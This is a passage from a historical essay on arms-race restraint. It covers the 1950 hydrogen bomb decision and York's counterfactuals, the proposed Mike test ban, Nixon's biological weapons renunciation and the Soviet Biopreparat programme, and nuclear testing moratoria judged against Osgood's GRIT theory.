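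On 31 January 1950 the three men met Truman for seven minutes. He asked whether the Russians could do it, and they all nodded. "In that case," he said, "we have no choice." That day he announced that work on the hydrogen bomb would continue, and in March he secretly ordered an all-out effort.

Bundy thought Truman chose correctly between the two options in front of him, unilateral abstention and building as fast as possible. But nobody had shown Truman a third option, a ban on hydrogen bomb tests along the lines Fermi and Rabi had suggested. The debate was secret, the staff work was narrow, and Truman wanted to decide before the public began to argue. His question, whether the Soviets could build the weapon, was also incomplete. It did not address whether they would build it regardless of what the Americans did, or how much it would matter if they did.

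### Would the Soviets have held back?

Soviet scientists had thought about fusion weapons long before Truman's announcement. *Thermonuclear Milestones* (Goncharov, 1996) reports that in September 1945 the physicist Yakov Frenkel suggested using an atomic bomb to start fusion. Spies were also sending information from America. According to the American Institute of Physics' *From Graduate Studies to Bomb Design*, a group under Igor Tamm that included Andrei Sakharov joined the Soviet work in June 1948. Sakharov became the leading designer of Soviet hydrogen bombs and later a famous dissident.

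In 1982 Bundy saw no sign that the Soviet government had hesitated, but Soviet archives later gave some evidence of delay. Goncharov, in *The Race Accelerates*, explains that the government's 1948 orders were only to check whether a superbomb was feasible. Scientists had drafted proposals for a larger effort by mid-1949, but Soviet leaders put off any new decision until Truman's announcement. The committee in charge of the nuclear programme took up the subject within four days. On 26 February 1950 the Council of Ministers ordered scientists to develop two designs and to finish a full-scale version of the first by 1954.

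The order of events suggests that the Americans prompted the Soviet decision, but the Soviets might have gone ahead even if Truman had not. They had tested their first atomic bomb, which had been their highest priority, only five months earlier, so a decision on the next weapon may have been due anyway.

Sakharov was sure that Soviet leaders would have gone ahead with the hydrogen bomb even if the United States had renounced it. In his memoirs, quoted in EncycloSearch's *Andrei Sakharov*, he wrote that they would have taken any American renunciation as either "a clever feint" or a sign of stupidity. Either way, they would have avoided the trap and exploited the mistake at once. He meant chiefly Stalin and Lavrentiy Beria, the former secret police chief who ran the nuclear programme. Sakharov therefore thought that American academics had treated Teller unfairly.

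Sakharov had no direct knowledge of what Stalin would have decided. He was a young theorist in early 1950 and moved to the secret weapons laboratory only that March. But he came to know the programme and the people who ran it far better than anyone in Washington, and he had no wish to flatter them. I trust his judgment that the Soviets would not have copied a unilateral promise. Goncharov's account suggests only that, without an American programme, they might have started later and worked with less urgency.

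It also matters less to the majority's case than it seems to, because the signatories were prepared for the Soviets to build the weapon. They hoped American restraint would set an example, and they relied on the atomic stockpile for protection if it did not.

### What waiting would have cost

Herbert York was a physicist and a former director of Livermore, the second nuclear weapons laboratory in the United States. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975), and later in his book *The Advisors*, he asked what would have happened if the United States had followed the committee's advice and the Soviet Union had ignored the example.

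His argument depends on what each country tested. On 1 November 1952 the United States set off Mike, an experimental device too large to use as a weapon, with a yield of 10 megatons (10 million tons of TNT). On 12 August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a bomb it called the Layer Cake, in which layers of fusion fuel surrounded a fission core. People who thought the race had been close often pointed out that these tests were only nine months apart.

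But the Layer Cake was not equivalent to Mike. It yielded about 400 kilotons, and Soviet designers found no practical way to make it much more powerful. Even King, a pure fission bomb that the Americans had also tested in November 1952, yielded more, at 500 kilotons. The Soviets first tested a bomb comparable to Mike on 22 November 1955, three years after the American test.

York imagined two alternatives. In both, the United States abstains in 1950, continues to improve its fission bombs, and starts a crash programme as soon as it detects the Layer Cake.

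| Event | What happened | York's most probable alternative | York's worst plausible alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Layer Cake | August 1953 | August 1953 | August 1953 |
| First American superbomb test | November 1952 | September 1955 to April 1956 | September 1955 to April 1956 |
| First Soviet superbomb test | November 1955 | 1957 or 1958 | November 1955 |

The American dates are based on the actual programme, which took 33 months from Truman's announcement to the Mike test. At the same pace, a programme started in August 1953 would have finished in the spring of 1956. York thought that a later programme might have gone faster, because it would have had better computers, results from boosted bombs and wider political support. In his worst case, the result could therefore have ranged from an American lead of about two months to a Soviet lead of about five. He argued that a gap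 of a few months would hardly have mattered, because a country needs several years to turn a successful test into a large stock of weapons, and the Americans could produce them faster.

A weakness in York's argument is its assumption that the Americans would have solved the design problem on schedule. *The H-Bomb* (Hirsch and Mathews, 1990) draws on a secret history that the physicist Hans Bethe wrote in 1952. Within months of Truman's decision, calculations showed that the original Super would not work. It needed huge amounts of tritium, a form of hydrogen. The reactor capacity used to make one kilogram of tritium could have made about 70 kilograms of plutonium, enough for more than a dozen atomic bombs. Even with enough tritium, the reaction would probably have died out.

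The solution came in early 1951. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam proposed using an atomic bomb to compress a separate package of fusion fuel, and Teller saw that radiation from the bomb could do the compressing. Bethe thought they had found this "by a series of accidents." One was the design of a test that the laboratory had added in response to the Soviet atomic bomb. A programme that began in 1953 might have missed the idea for years. But Soviet designers needed luck too, and in York's scenarios they would not have known from an American success that a solution existed.

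York also had the benefit of hindsight. In January 1950 nobody could tell Truman that the Soviets would need almost six more years. If the Soviets had found the two-stage design when the Americans did and tested it in November 1952, an American programme that started then and took 33 months would not have caught up until August 1955.

In that case American safety would have depended on the committee's claim about retaliation, which is fairly sound. About seven bombs the size of King would destroy as much area as one Mike, by the two-thirds rule. By 1955 the United States had roughly 3,000 nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union about 200, and the Americans had long-range bombers and bases close to Soviet territory. I doubt a few Soviet hydrogen bombs would have made attacking such a country attractive, though they might have made Soviet leaders bolder in a crisis.

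Bundy accepted York's technical case that waiting was probably safe for the country, and he called Strauss's fear that the Americans would have had no time to catch up "almost surely nonsense." But he did not think Truman or any other president could have waited without terrible political damage once the Soviets appeared to have broken through.

York thought that abstaining might, at best, have delayed the invention of the hydrogen bomb until Eisenhower and Khrushchev were in power, and that they might have agreed to limit it. He put the chance of this well below even but thought the benefit would have been great enough to justify a small risk.

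### What the American tests gave away

If American tests helped the Soviets, the decision to build the bomb also shortened the lead it was meant to secure. Hirsch and Mathews suggested that the help came through fallout. Strong compression packs the neutrons in a bomb closely together, so heavy atoms absorb many of them and turn into unusual elements. Researchers discovered two new elements, einsteinium and fermium, in debris from the Mike test. Bethe said competent scientists could have worked out from such traces that the fuel had been compressed, which he called the "key to the whole business." British scientists told him they had learned this from Soviet debris that the Americans had given them.

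Hirsch and Mathews admitted they did not know whether the Soviets had done the same. Bethe thought the three years between Mike and the Soviet test of 1955 were about as long as the Soviets would have needed to study the debris and build a bomb. York also thought the debris had probably helped them.

Goncharov's later account makes this doubtful. Sakharov had already suggested in January 1949 that an atomic explosion could compress the Layer Cake, but the difficulty was how to achieve that compression. In January 1954, more than 14 months after Mike, Sakharov and his colleague Yakov Zeldovich wrote a memo proposing that hot gases from one bomb should squeeze the fuel in another. They did not yet see that radiation could do this. Soviet participants later said that they had bungled their analysis of Mike's fallout.

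News of American success seems to have helped more. A month after Mike, Beria ordered the weapons laboratory to make every effort to finish the Layer Cake. On 1 March 1954 the Americans tested Bravo, which yielded 15 megatons. Soviet physicists had just given up on their own version of the original Super, and they knew that the Layer Cake could not produce such a large explosion. Their only remaining option was a two-stage bomb, and in March and April they worked out that radiation could compress the fuel. They tested a bomb based on this idea 20 months later.

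Goncharov worked on the Soviet two-stage bomb himself and had reason to present it as a Soviet invention. He also says the work moved too fast to leave many documents. But the memo of January 1954 is good evidence that the Soviets had not learned the design from Mike's debris. His account also supports York's guess that the Soviets would have taken longer without American tests, although they had begun looking for two-stage designs before Mike and might have found one anyway.

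The Americans had overestimated how much an earlier leak helped the Soviets. Klaus Fuchs confessed to spying four days before Truman's announcement, and the fear that he had given the Soviets a head start helped lead to the all-out order in March. Bethe pointed out that Fuchs knew only the design that failed. Fuchs's documents did include a scheme for using radiation to compress a small starting charge, but according to Goncharov, Soviet scientists thought it too complicated and set it aside.

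### A test ban before the first test

The last attempt to stop the weapon came in 1952. The State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952) record a meeting on 6 May between officials and five advisers, who included Oppenheimer, Vannevar Bush and Allen Dulles, then at the CIA. That month the panel agreed to propose postponing the Mike test, and Bush took the idea to Acheson.

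Bush wanted to use the delay to seek an agreement with the Soviets that neither side would test a hydrogen bomb. He thought this was the only kind of agreement possible at the time, because it would be "self-policing," meaning that each side would know at once if the other broke it. The Soviets had rejected earlier American plans that required inspectors on their territory, and this one required none. Both countries could still have studied the weapon on paper.

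A ban of this kind meets some of the conditions for restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's models. A country could secretly prepare a device, but testing it would reveal the violation years before the country had a large stockpile, giving the other side time to respond. The ban also had to come before the first successful test, because afterwards everyone would know that the weapon worked, and the country that was behind would want to catch up.

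Stalin might well have rejected the proposal. He would have had to cancel the Layer Cake test that his government was already planning and accept a freeze that left the Americans with far more atomic bombs. If Sakharov was right about how Soviet leaders thought, they would have suspected a trap. But making the offer carried little risk for the Americans. York judged that they could safely wait years, and Bush was asking for a postponement. If the Soviets had refused, the Americans would also have had evidence for something they had so far only assumed about their rival.

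Acheson would not try to change the plan, which by then had too much technical and political momentum. According to Bundy, nobody asked Truman to delay the test to pursue a ban. Some people did suggest waiting until after the presidential election, but Truman objected that this would let politics affect national security, and the Mike test went ahead three days before the vote.

In 1954 the government held hearings on whether Oppenheimer could be trusted with secrets, and he lost his security clearance. His opposition to the hydrogen bomb was among the charges. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* prints an exchange in which he first said that the committee's opposition had not been unqualified and permanent, then conceded that its annex had opposed the whole programme. His accusers also used against him his support for postponing the Mike test. Bush, who kept his reputation, testified at the same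 hearings that the test had been "a grave error" and that those who had pushed it through without first trying for an agreement had "a great deal to answer for."

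## Biological weapons: American renunciation and Soviet expansion

In 1949 Oppenheimer's committee asked Truman to give up the hydrogen bomb without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same, and to rely on atomic bombs if the Soviets built one anyway. Truman refused. Twenty years later President Richard Nixon took a similar step by renouncing biological weapons, which spread disease or natural toxins, but the Soviet Union did not follow his example. As the Americans destroyed their stocks, it began building the largest biological weapons programme any country has had.

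### Preparing for a German attack

Germany's enemies had some reason to worry about germ warfare, because German agents had infected horses and mules meant for Allied armies in the First World War. In 1934 the British journalist Henry Wickham Steed published documents that supposedly showed German agents testing how germs would spread through the underground railways of Paris and London. Historians doubt the story, but it added to the alarm, and in 1936 the British government set up a committee on germ warfare.

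In Canada the main advocate of preparing for biological warfare was Frederick Banting, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering insulin. He travelled to London in late 1939 to urge the British to prepare, and he helped start Canadian research with private money. Britain opened a biological laboratory at Porton Down, its chemical warfare station, in 1940. By 1943 Britain had five million contaminated cattle cakes that it could drop on German farmland in retaliation. The American programme began in 1942, after a committee of scientists advised Stimson, the Secretary of War, that biological attacks were feasible. Stimson told Roosevelt that biological warfare was a "dirty business" but that the country had to be ready.

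Germany had almost nothing comparable. Hitler forbade offensive research in 1942, and although some officials and SS scientists pursued it anyway, Germany never had a biological weapon ready for use. In 1944 the Allies feared that German flying bombs would carry germs or toxins, but the bombs carried ordinary explosives. The Allies had made a similar mistake about a German atomic bomb, though Germany did have a serious atomic research project.

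Germany had better evidence of a rival's programme than Britain did. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes how two German intelligence officers collected reports from Soviet prisoners of war, some of whom had worked in military facilities. Some of the reports were wrong, but the Soviet Union had run a secret biological programme since 1928. Germany still did not build a large programme of its own, so fear of a rival did not automatically lead to one, even under a government as ruthless as Hitler's.

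The Allies were not wrong about every enemy, since Japan had a large programme and used biological weapons in China. But the British, Canadian and American programmes began mainly out of fear of Germany, and the American programme continued after Germany's defeat, with the Soviet Union as the new rival. The Americans gave Japanese scientists immunity from prosecution in return for their data, and Zilinskas credits information from Japan with reviving the Soviet programme after the war.

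### Nixon's renunciation

Melvin Laird, who became Nixon's secretary of defense in early 1969, wanted to end the American programme. Its budget had grown quickly in the 1960s, Congress was asking for hearings, and the government was already being criticised for using herbicides and tear gas in Vietnam. At Laird's urging, Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, ordered a review in May.

Kissinger also asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist he knew, for a paper on the subject. Meselson and his colleagues argued that a biological attack would kill large numbers of civilians but do little to win a war. They also warned that biological weapons could become a cheap substitute for nuclear ones. The United States could already deter or answer a biological attack with its nuclear weapons, so it gained little from having biological weapons as well. A poor country might gain a great deal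 from them, and it would learn from American research how to make them.

In the entry inequality, American work on biological weapons had almost no displacement benefit, because finishing first would not stop anyone else from finishing. The harm from acceleration was large, because each American advance made the weapons easier for others to copy. The case for stopping therefore did not depend on whether the Soviet Union stopped too.

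By Laird's account, none of the Joint Chiefs of Staff objected to ending the programme. They thought the weapons ineffective compared with nuclear ones, and asked only to keep defensive research and the chemical arsenal. On 25 November 1969 Nixon announced that the United States would unconditionally give up all methods of biological warfare and limit its research to defence. He extended the ban to toxins the following February, and by 1973 the government had destroyed its stocks, some of them in front of American and foreign reporters.

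Nixon's claim that biological weapons were militarily useless was misleading. Secret field trials had shown that they could kill on a huge scale, as Jonathan Tucker points out in *Biological warfare*, his Issues in Science and Technology review of a history of the American programme. He finds it plausible that American planners feared a "poor man's atomic bomb", and that Nixon's announcement was meant to persuade other countries that such weapons were not worth the effort. It was sensible for a nuclear power to give them up, but a government with its own test results would have had grounds to doubt the reason Nixon gave.

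### A treaty without inspectors

Nixon's decision helped the negotiations Britain was leading in Geneva. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. Its members promise never to develop, produce or keep biological agents or toxins except for peaceful purposes, such as making vaccines, and to destroy any weapons they have.

The United States and the Soviet Union produced the text by reworking a British draft. According to Virtual Biosecurity Center's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, they removed a ban on research and provisions for on-site verification. Losing the verification provisions probably mattered less than it sounds, because the British draft relied on United Nations investigations of complaints and had no routine inspections. Under the final text, a country that suspects cheating can complain to the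 Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Americans could accept a treaty they had no means of checking because they had already decided to give up biological weapons without one, so any Soviet promise was extra. But the treaty gave neither side any evidence about what the other was doing. The pledge that Fermi and Rabi had proposed for hydrogen bombs did not need inspectors because a test would probably be detected. Biological weapons are harder to detect because scientists can develop them in buildings that look like any other laboratory, with equipment that also makes medicines.

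### Biopreparat

Igor Domaradskij, a scientist who later worked in the Soviet programme, said that by the late 1960s it had achieved so little that the military command considered closing it down. Zilinskas gives two likely reasons. Most senior officers thought nuclear weapons had made biological ones unnecessary, which was also the American view. And Soviet biology was still recovering from Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics and had persuaded Stalin and Khrushchev to suppress it.

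Two men rescued the programme. One was Yuri Ovchinnikov, a gifted biochemist who advised the Politburo, the Soviet Union's highest political body. He saw that Western scientists were learning to alter genes and that his country was falling far behind. In 1970 or early 1971 he reportedly sent the party's Central Committee a memorandum arguing that modern biotechnology could produce weapons. According to several scientists who knew him, he cared little about the weapons and wanted money and influence for Soviet biology. He is supposed to have said that nobody in the Central Committee would pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support." The other was General Yefim Smirnov, who had directed the military's biological programme since 1954 and believed in it.

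Soviet leaders decided to expand their biological weapons programme before they signed the convention. Zilinskas dates the decision to between 1969 and 1971, while Virtual Biosecurity Center puts it at the very end of 1971. A top-secret order of 1971 called for a new organisation, Biopreparat, which was founded in April 1974. It was nominally a civilian enterprise making medicines and vaccines, but it secretly answered to the Ministry of Defence. Including the military's own institutes, the programme eventually employed up to 65,000 people at dozens of sites. Its scientists used genetic engineering to try to create strains more dangerous than those found in nature.

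Nobody outside Russia knows exactly what the weapons were for, because the archives remain closed. Former scientists who spoke to Zilinskas and his co-author Milton Leitenberg lacked the clearance to see war plans. They guessed that the Soviet Union would have used the weapons on the survivors of a nuclear war, and many thought the target was China, whose troops had fought Soviet troops on the border in 1969. If they were right, fear of an American programme was only part of the motive, and American renunciation could not have removed the rest.

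### Sverdlovsk and the defectors

In April and May 1979, anthrax killed between 66 and 300 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, according to Statecraft's *How to Catch a Lab Leak*. The authorities seized doctors' records and blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence agencies suspected an accident at a secret weapons plant, and the CIA brought in Meselson to help assess the evidence. Meselson, whose advice had helped end the American programme, came to think the Soviet explanation was plausible. In the 1990s he led the investigation that disproved it by showing that the victims had been downwind of a military compound.

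For ten years, Sverdlovsk was the West's best clue to the Soviet programme. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the Federation of American Scientists' summary of Leitenberg and Zilinskas's 2012 book, quotes their verdict that American intelligence on the subject in the 1970s was "meager and often of dubious value." In October 1989, Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and described the programme's size and its work on engineered pathogens.

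Kremlin documents published in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) show how Soviet officials reacted. In January 1990 the Foreign Ministry cautiously suggested exchanging some information with the Americans. Dmitri Yazov, the defence minister, objected that this would contradict every Soviet statement that the country had never had biological weapons, and the Foreign Ministry backed down. The British and American ambassadors protested in May. The next day Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member in charge of military industry, sent President Mikhail Gorbachev a very selective account of the programme. In August the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told his American counterpart that the Soviet Union had no biological weapons.

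Hoffman concludes that Soviet officials lied to the world, to each other and to their own president. Talking to a rival's leaders may therefore not be enough to settle a race, since they may not know what their own side is doing.

In 1992 Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed and had broken the convention. That year Ken Alibek, who had been Biopreparat's second-in-command, left for the United States and gave the fullest account of the programme yet. In December 1991 he had toured American sites with a Soviet team. By his own account, he had expected to find an offensive programme and was shocked to see only abandoned buildings and civilian research. He said his superiors wanted a report claiming that the Americans did have an offensive programme.

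### Why the Soviets thought the Americans were cheating

Alibek's surprise suggests that at least some senior people in the programme sincerely believed that the United States had one too. Every former weapons scientist whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed had attended briefings at which officers of the KGB, the Soviet security service, said that the United States was still developing biological weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. Some of the scientists thought the briefings were crude.

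The belief had once been true, since the United States did have a large chemical and biological weapons programme in 1967. In August of that year, according to the former American intelligence analyst Raymond Garthoff, whom Zilinskas quotes, a secret Soviet decree reviewed evidence of the programme and called for matching preparations. Garthoff never obtained the decree and found only a reference to it in an index of closed files.

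After 1969 the Soviets had chances to correct their belief that the American programme continued. In August 1972 a delegation led by the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, visited former American weapons laboratories that were becoming cancer research centres. He complained that the visit was superficial. A tour of empty buildings could not rule out work elsewhere, and the standard Soviet story was that the Americans had moved their programme into universities and private companies. Soviet officials were about to hide their own weapons programme behind civilian laboratories, through Biopreparat, so they would have found it easy to imagine Americans doing the same.

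In 1975 a Senate investigation revealed that the CIA had broken the American promise by keeping a small amount of toxin that Nixon had ordered destroyed. The amount was far too small for a weapons programme, but it showed that an American agency could ignore the president's order for five years.

A more serious charge is that American intelligence deliberately encouraged the Soviet belief. Garthoff (2000), in *Polyakov's Run*, argued that the United States had used double agents to tell the Soviets that it was running a secret biological programme. One of them was Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence (GRU) officer secretly working for the Americans. Leitenberg and Zilinskas also concluded that the deception took place and called it "a horrendous mistake by the United States."

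A related operation involving chemical weapons makes the story easier to believe. The journalist David Wise told C-SPAN that for about two decades an American sergeant, Joseph Cassidy, pretended to spy for the GRU while working for the FBI. With the approval of the Joint Chiefs, he gave the Soviets real secrets to win their trust, along with a nerve gas formula intended to mislead them. The operation shows that American officials were willing to run this kind of deception and that the GRU could fall for it, though it is not evidence about biological weapons.

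The evidence that the deception changed Soviet policy is much weaker and rests mainly on timing. By Garthoff's account, Soviet leaders stepped up biological work in January 1973, at about the time the false reports arrived. But if the dates for the main decision are right, they had already committed to the expansion by the end of 1971. The Federation of American Scientists summarises Leitenberg and Zilinskas as claiming only that the deception may have reinforced a belief the Soviets already held. In 2016 Zilinskas listed six factors behind the expansion, and the deception was not among them.

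He also doubted that the most senior intelligence officers were fooled, because he thought the heads of the KGB and GRU must have seen raw reports showing that the Americans had stopped. The GRU habitually exaggerated American strength to the General Staff, the military's planning body, which used the exaggerations to win money from the Politburo. His claim about the raw reports is an inference, since nobody has published them, but it fits how Ovchinnikov and Smirnov argued for their programme. They needed an American threat to justify it, so they had no reason to look hard for evidence that the threat had gone.

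Before 1971 some Soviet officers wanted to close the biological programme because they thought nuclear weapons had made it pointless. Zilinskas thinks Nixon's decision might have strengthened their position, since the Americans had publicly reached the same conclusion. Smirnov's best reply was that the Americans were lying. If the deception did any harm, it was probably by helping him in this argument. False reports of a secret American programme, if they arrived early enough, would have supported his claim and weakened the only people in Moscow who might have followed the American example.

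### Did American restraint fail?

On one reading, American restraint plainly failed. The United States gave up its weapons without asking for anything in return, then signed a treaty it could not check, and the Soviet Union used the treaty as cover for an enormous expansion. The Americans learned the truth 17 years after the signing, and only because a scientist defected. American restraint may even have made the weapons more attractive. Zilinskas argues that they appealed to the Soviet General Staff partly because no other country would know about them or be able to defend against them. If the United States had continued to study offensive weapons, it might have prepared better defences. Its mistake could easily have led to disaster, because nobody can say what would have happened in a war.

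Defenders of the renunciation can grant all of this and still argue that an American programme would not have stopped the Soviet one. Smirnov and Ovchinnikov won support by claiming that the Americans were ahead, and a real American programme would have proved them right. The United States also did not need biological weapons to deter a biological attack, because it could have retaliated with the thousands of nuclear weapons it had throughout the period.

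American research could also have helped the Soviet Union directly, since another twenty years of development would have produced more for spies to steal. After the renunciation, the United States declassified many documents from its old programme, and the Federation of American Scientists reports that a later Soviet weapon closely resembled an American design described in them. Meselson had worried about poor countries copying American work, but the clearest known case involved a superpower.

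American restraint also lasted after Pasechnik and Alibek revealed the Soviet programme. The United States protested and asked for inspections, but did not start making biological weapons again. It could accuse the Soviet Union of breaking the treaty without having to explain a programme of its own. However, American officials admitted in 2001 that the CIA had secretly built and tested a Soviet-style germ bomb, without any pathogen in it, to study the threat. They considered this work defensive, but some arms control experts thought it broke the treaty.

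The second reading is more convincing about how much the United States lost through restraint. The danger from Soviet weapons was real, but an American biological arsenal would have done little to reduce it. The hope that the Soviet Union would follow was disappointed, but American policy had not depended on it. The case is less reassuring for builders in other fields. The United States could be wrong about its rival without losing much because it had another weapon that served the same purpose. A builder without a substitute would have lost much more, and might well have resumed work as soon as it suspected cheating.

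### Compliance and verification since 1992

In September 1992 Russia, the United States and Britain agreed to visits to each other's biological facilities. The plan broke down, and outsiders have never inspected Russia's three main military biological institutes. Vladimir Putin's government withdrew Yeltsin's admission and officially maintains that the Soviet programme was purely defensive. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports that Leitenberg and Zilinskas think the old strains are probably still in freezers at Russian military laboratories.

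Leitenberg and Zilinskas thought that Russia might have kept parts of an offensive programme, but also that the truth might be better than people feared, since nobody outside knew what went on in the institutes. The American government has gone further, stating in its compliance reports since 2021, including the one of April 2022, that Russia has an offensive biological programme in violation of the convention. The reports give the public little evidence for this.

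Russia denies the charge and accuses the United States in return. After invading Ukraine in 2022, it claimed that the Americans were running military biological work in Ukrainian laboratories and asked the Security Council to investigate. Only Russia and China voted for the proposal. The accusation closely resembles the old Soviet claim that the Americans had hidden their programme in civilian institutions. Without inspections, neither government can convince doubters that it is innocent.

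Members of the convention spent more than six years negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations and inspection visits, but the United States rejected it in July 2001. American officials argued that it would not catch a determined cheat and would expose the secrets of drug companies and defensive laboratories. Both objections have some merit, because a small laboratory can switch quickly between permitted and forbidden work. But visits might have made a programme with dozens of sites and tens of thousands of workers much harder to hide.

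In December 2022 members set up a working group to strengthen the convention, with verification on its agenda, and hoped it would finish by the end of 2025. In September 2025 President Donald Trump told the United Nations that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. As of 2026 the convention still has no inspectors.

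## Nuclear test moratoria, the arms cuts of 1991 and South Africa's disarmament

The United States could give up biological weapons because it had nuclear ones to fall back on. Neither it nor the Soviet Union had anything to replace nuclear weapons with, so their restraint was mostly limited to pausing tests or withdrawing weapons they no longer wanted. Only South Africa has built a nuclear arsenal of its own and then destroyed it.

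### The moratorium of 1958 to 1961

Serious efforts to stop nuclear testing began after fallout from the 1954 Bravo test poisoned the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. In a meeting that May, President Eisenhower complained that everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers," according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents. He thought accepting a moratorium could put the Russians in a difficult position, but he was reluctant to overrule the Atomic Energy Commission, which wanted to keep testing.

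On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished a series of tests, announced that it would stop testing but reserved the right to resume if others did not stop too. The Americans and British were about to start a series of their own and went ahead. Eisenhower's government had set up the Ad Hoc Working Group on the Technical Feasibility of a Cessation of Nuclear Testing (1958) to study which side would lose more from a halt. The group expected Soviet weapons to improve somewhat through leaks and espionage even if nobody tested. According to the State Department's record, it could not agree whether a halt would be a net military gain or loss for the United States. Eisenhower's science advisers then argued that a halt would preserve an American lead.

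In August Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year from 31 October, when treaty talks would begin, if the Soviets stopped too. The Soviets, who had resumed testing that autumn, set off two more bombs in the first days of November and then stopped, though nobody had signed an agreement.

The talks soon stalled over verification. Experts from both sides had agreed in Geneva on a network of about 170 monitoring stations, but American tests in late 1958 showed that small underground explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had assumed. American physicists then calculated that setting off an explosion inside a huge underground cavity, a technique called decoupling, could weaken the shaking by a factor of up to 300. An American experiment in 1966 achieved a factor of about 70.

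The halt continued anyway, on looser and looser terms. In August 1959, as Time reported, the United States and Britain extended it to the end of the year, and the Soviet Union said it would not test until another country did. That December, Eisenhower said the United States was free to resume testing but would give notice first. France, which had not joined the halt, tested its first bomb in February 1960.

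During the moratorium, both superpowers prepared for its end. Los Alamos secretly ran experiments that started chain reactions releasing less energy than a pound of TNT. Burr and Montford (2003) describe pressure on Eisenhower and Kennedy to resume testing so that the laboratories could develop small battlefield weapons. On 10 July 1961, Khrushchev told a meeting of scientists that the Soviet Union would resume testing that autumn. Sakharov passed him a note warning that this would help the Americans more, and Khrushchev publicly rebuked him at length.

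The Soviet government announced on 30 August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, that it would resume testing, and it tested two days later. It carried out more than 50 tests by early November, including one of 50 megatons, the largest explosion ever set off. A series that large takes months to prepare. The Americans carried out a small underground test on 15 September but did not begin a full series in the atmosphere until April 1962.

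American officials had worried mainly about hidden underground tests, but the Soviets ended the moratorium openly. The Americans could easily detect the explosions, but they had missed the preparation, which gave the Soviets a head start of almost eight months in atmospheric testing. Fudenberg and Koh's model has the same weakness when a firm can develop a capability long before its rivals see it. In March 1962 Kennedy promised never again to offer a moratorium without inspection.

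### Kennedy's pledge and Osgood's theory

The world's nuclear powers carried out 178 tests in 1962, more than in any other year. After the Cuban missile crisis that October, Kennedy and Khrushchev exchanged letters about a treaty to ban tests but could not agree on the number of inspections. Khrushchev would allow two or three a year on Soviet territory, and Kennedy wanted at least seven.

In a speech at American University in Washington on 10 June 1963, Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. He also called on Americans to reconsider their attitude to the Soviet Union. The Soviet press printed the speech in full, and the Soviet government soon stopped jamming most Western broadcasts. On 2 July Khrushchev proposed banning all tests except those underground. Other countries could detect the banned tests from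 outside, so this ended the argument over inspections. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August.

A year earlier, the American psychologist Charles Osgood had proposed something similar in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). He thought hostile governments see each other's offers as tricks, so one side has to earn trust through its actions. It should say publicly that it wants to reduce tension, then take a series of small steps, announcing each in advance and carrying it out on schedule even if the rival has promised nothing. The rival should be able to check each step, and no step should weaken the ability to retaliate. If the rival responds in kind, the next steps can be larger. If the rival takes advantage, the first side resists just enough to restore the earlier position and then continues making offers. Osgood called this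 graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT.

The sociologist Amitai Etzioni's 1967 article "The Kennedy Experiment" treated the summer of 1963 as a trial of such ideas, and many writers since have cited that summer as the theory's best success. The sequence of speech, friendly response and treaty fits the theory. But Khrushchev had agreed to hold talks in Moscow before Kennedy spoke, and Kennedy announced them in the same speech. The Cuban missile crisis had also frightened both leaders, and Khrushchev was quarrelling openly with China. Any of these might have produced a treaty without the pledge.

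Kennedy's pledge was also conditional from the start, whereas Osgood wanted the first steps to go ahead whatever the rival did. It required little of the Americans, because they had finished their atmospheric series the previous November. The treaty allowed underground testing, and both countries carried out most of their tests after signing it. To win over the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Kennedy promised to test vigorously underground and to keep laboratories ready to resume atmospheric tests if the Soviets did. France and China refused to sign, and China went on testing in the atmosphere until 1980. But the superpowers kept to the treaty through the rest of the Cold War, making it the most durable restraint they agreed on while they still saw each other as mortal enemies.

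### Gorbachev's unanswered moratorium

Mikhail Gorbachev came closer to following Osgood's advice. In July 1985 he announced that the Soviet Union would stop all nuclear tests from 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, until the end of the year, and for longer if the United States joined. The United States kept testing, but he extended the halt several times. The United States carried out about two dozen tests during the halt, which ended after more than 18 months when the Soviets resumed testing on 26 February 1987.

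Ronald Reagan's government gave several reasons for refusing. The Soviets had just finished a busy series of tests, as they had in 1958, and American officials remembered how suddenly they had resumed testing in 1961. Seismologists disagreed about how small an explosion they could detect. The government also wanted to keep testing because it was developing new warheads and studying a laser, powered by a nuclear explosion, that might shoot down missiles. It argued that any country relying on nuclear weapons had to test them. Better verification would have removed only some of these objections.

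GRIT relies on the rival responding once it believes the offer is sincere. The Reagan administration might have believed Gorbachev completely and still refused to stop testing, because it valued its own tests more than an end to Soviet ones.

Gorbachev's test moratorium did bring some progress. In 1986 the Soviet Academy of Sciences allowed American seismologists working with the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private environmental group, to set up instruments near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. This weakened the old claim that the Soviets would never admit foreign monitors. The two governments began new talks on testing in late 1987, and each measured an explosion at the other's test site in 1988.

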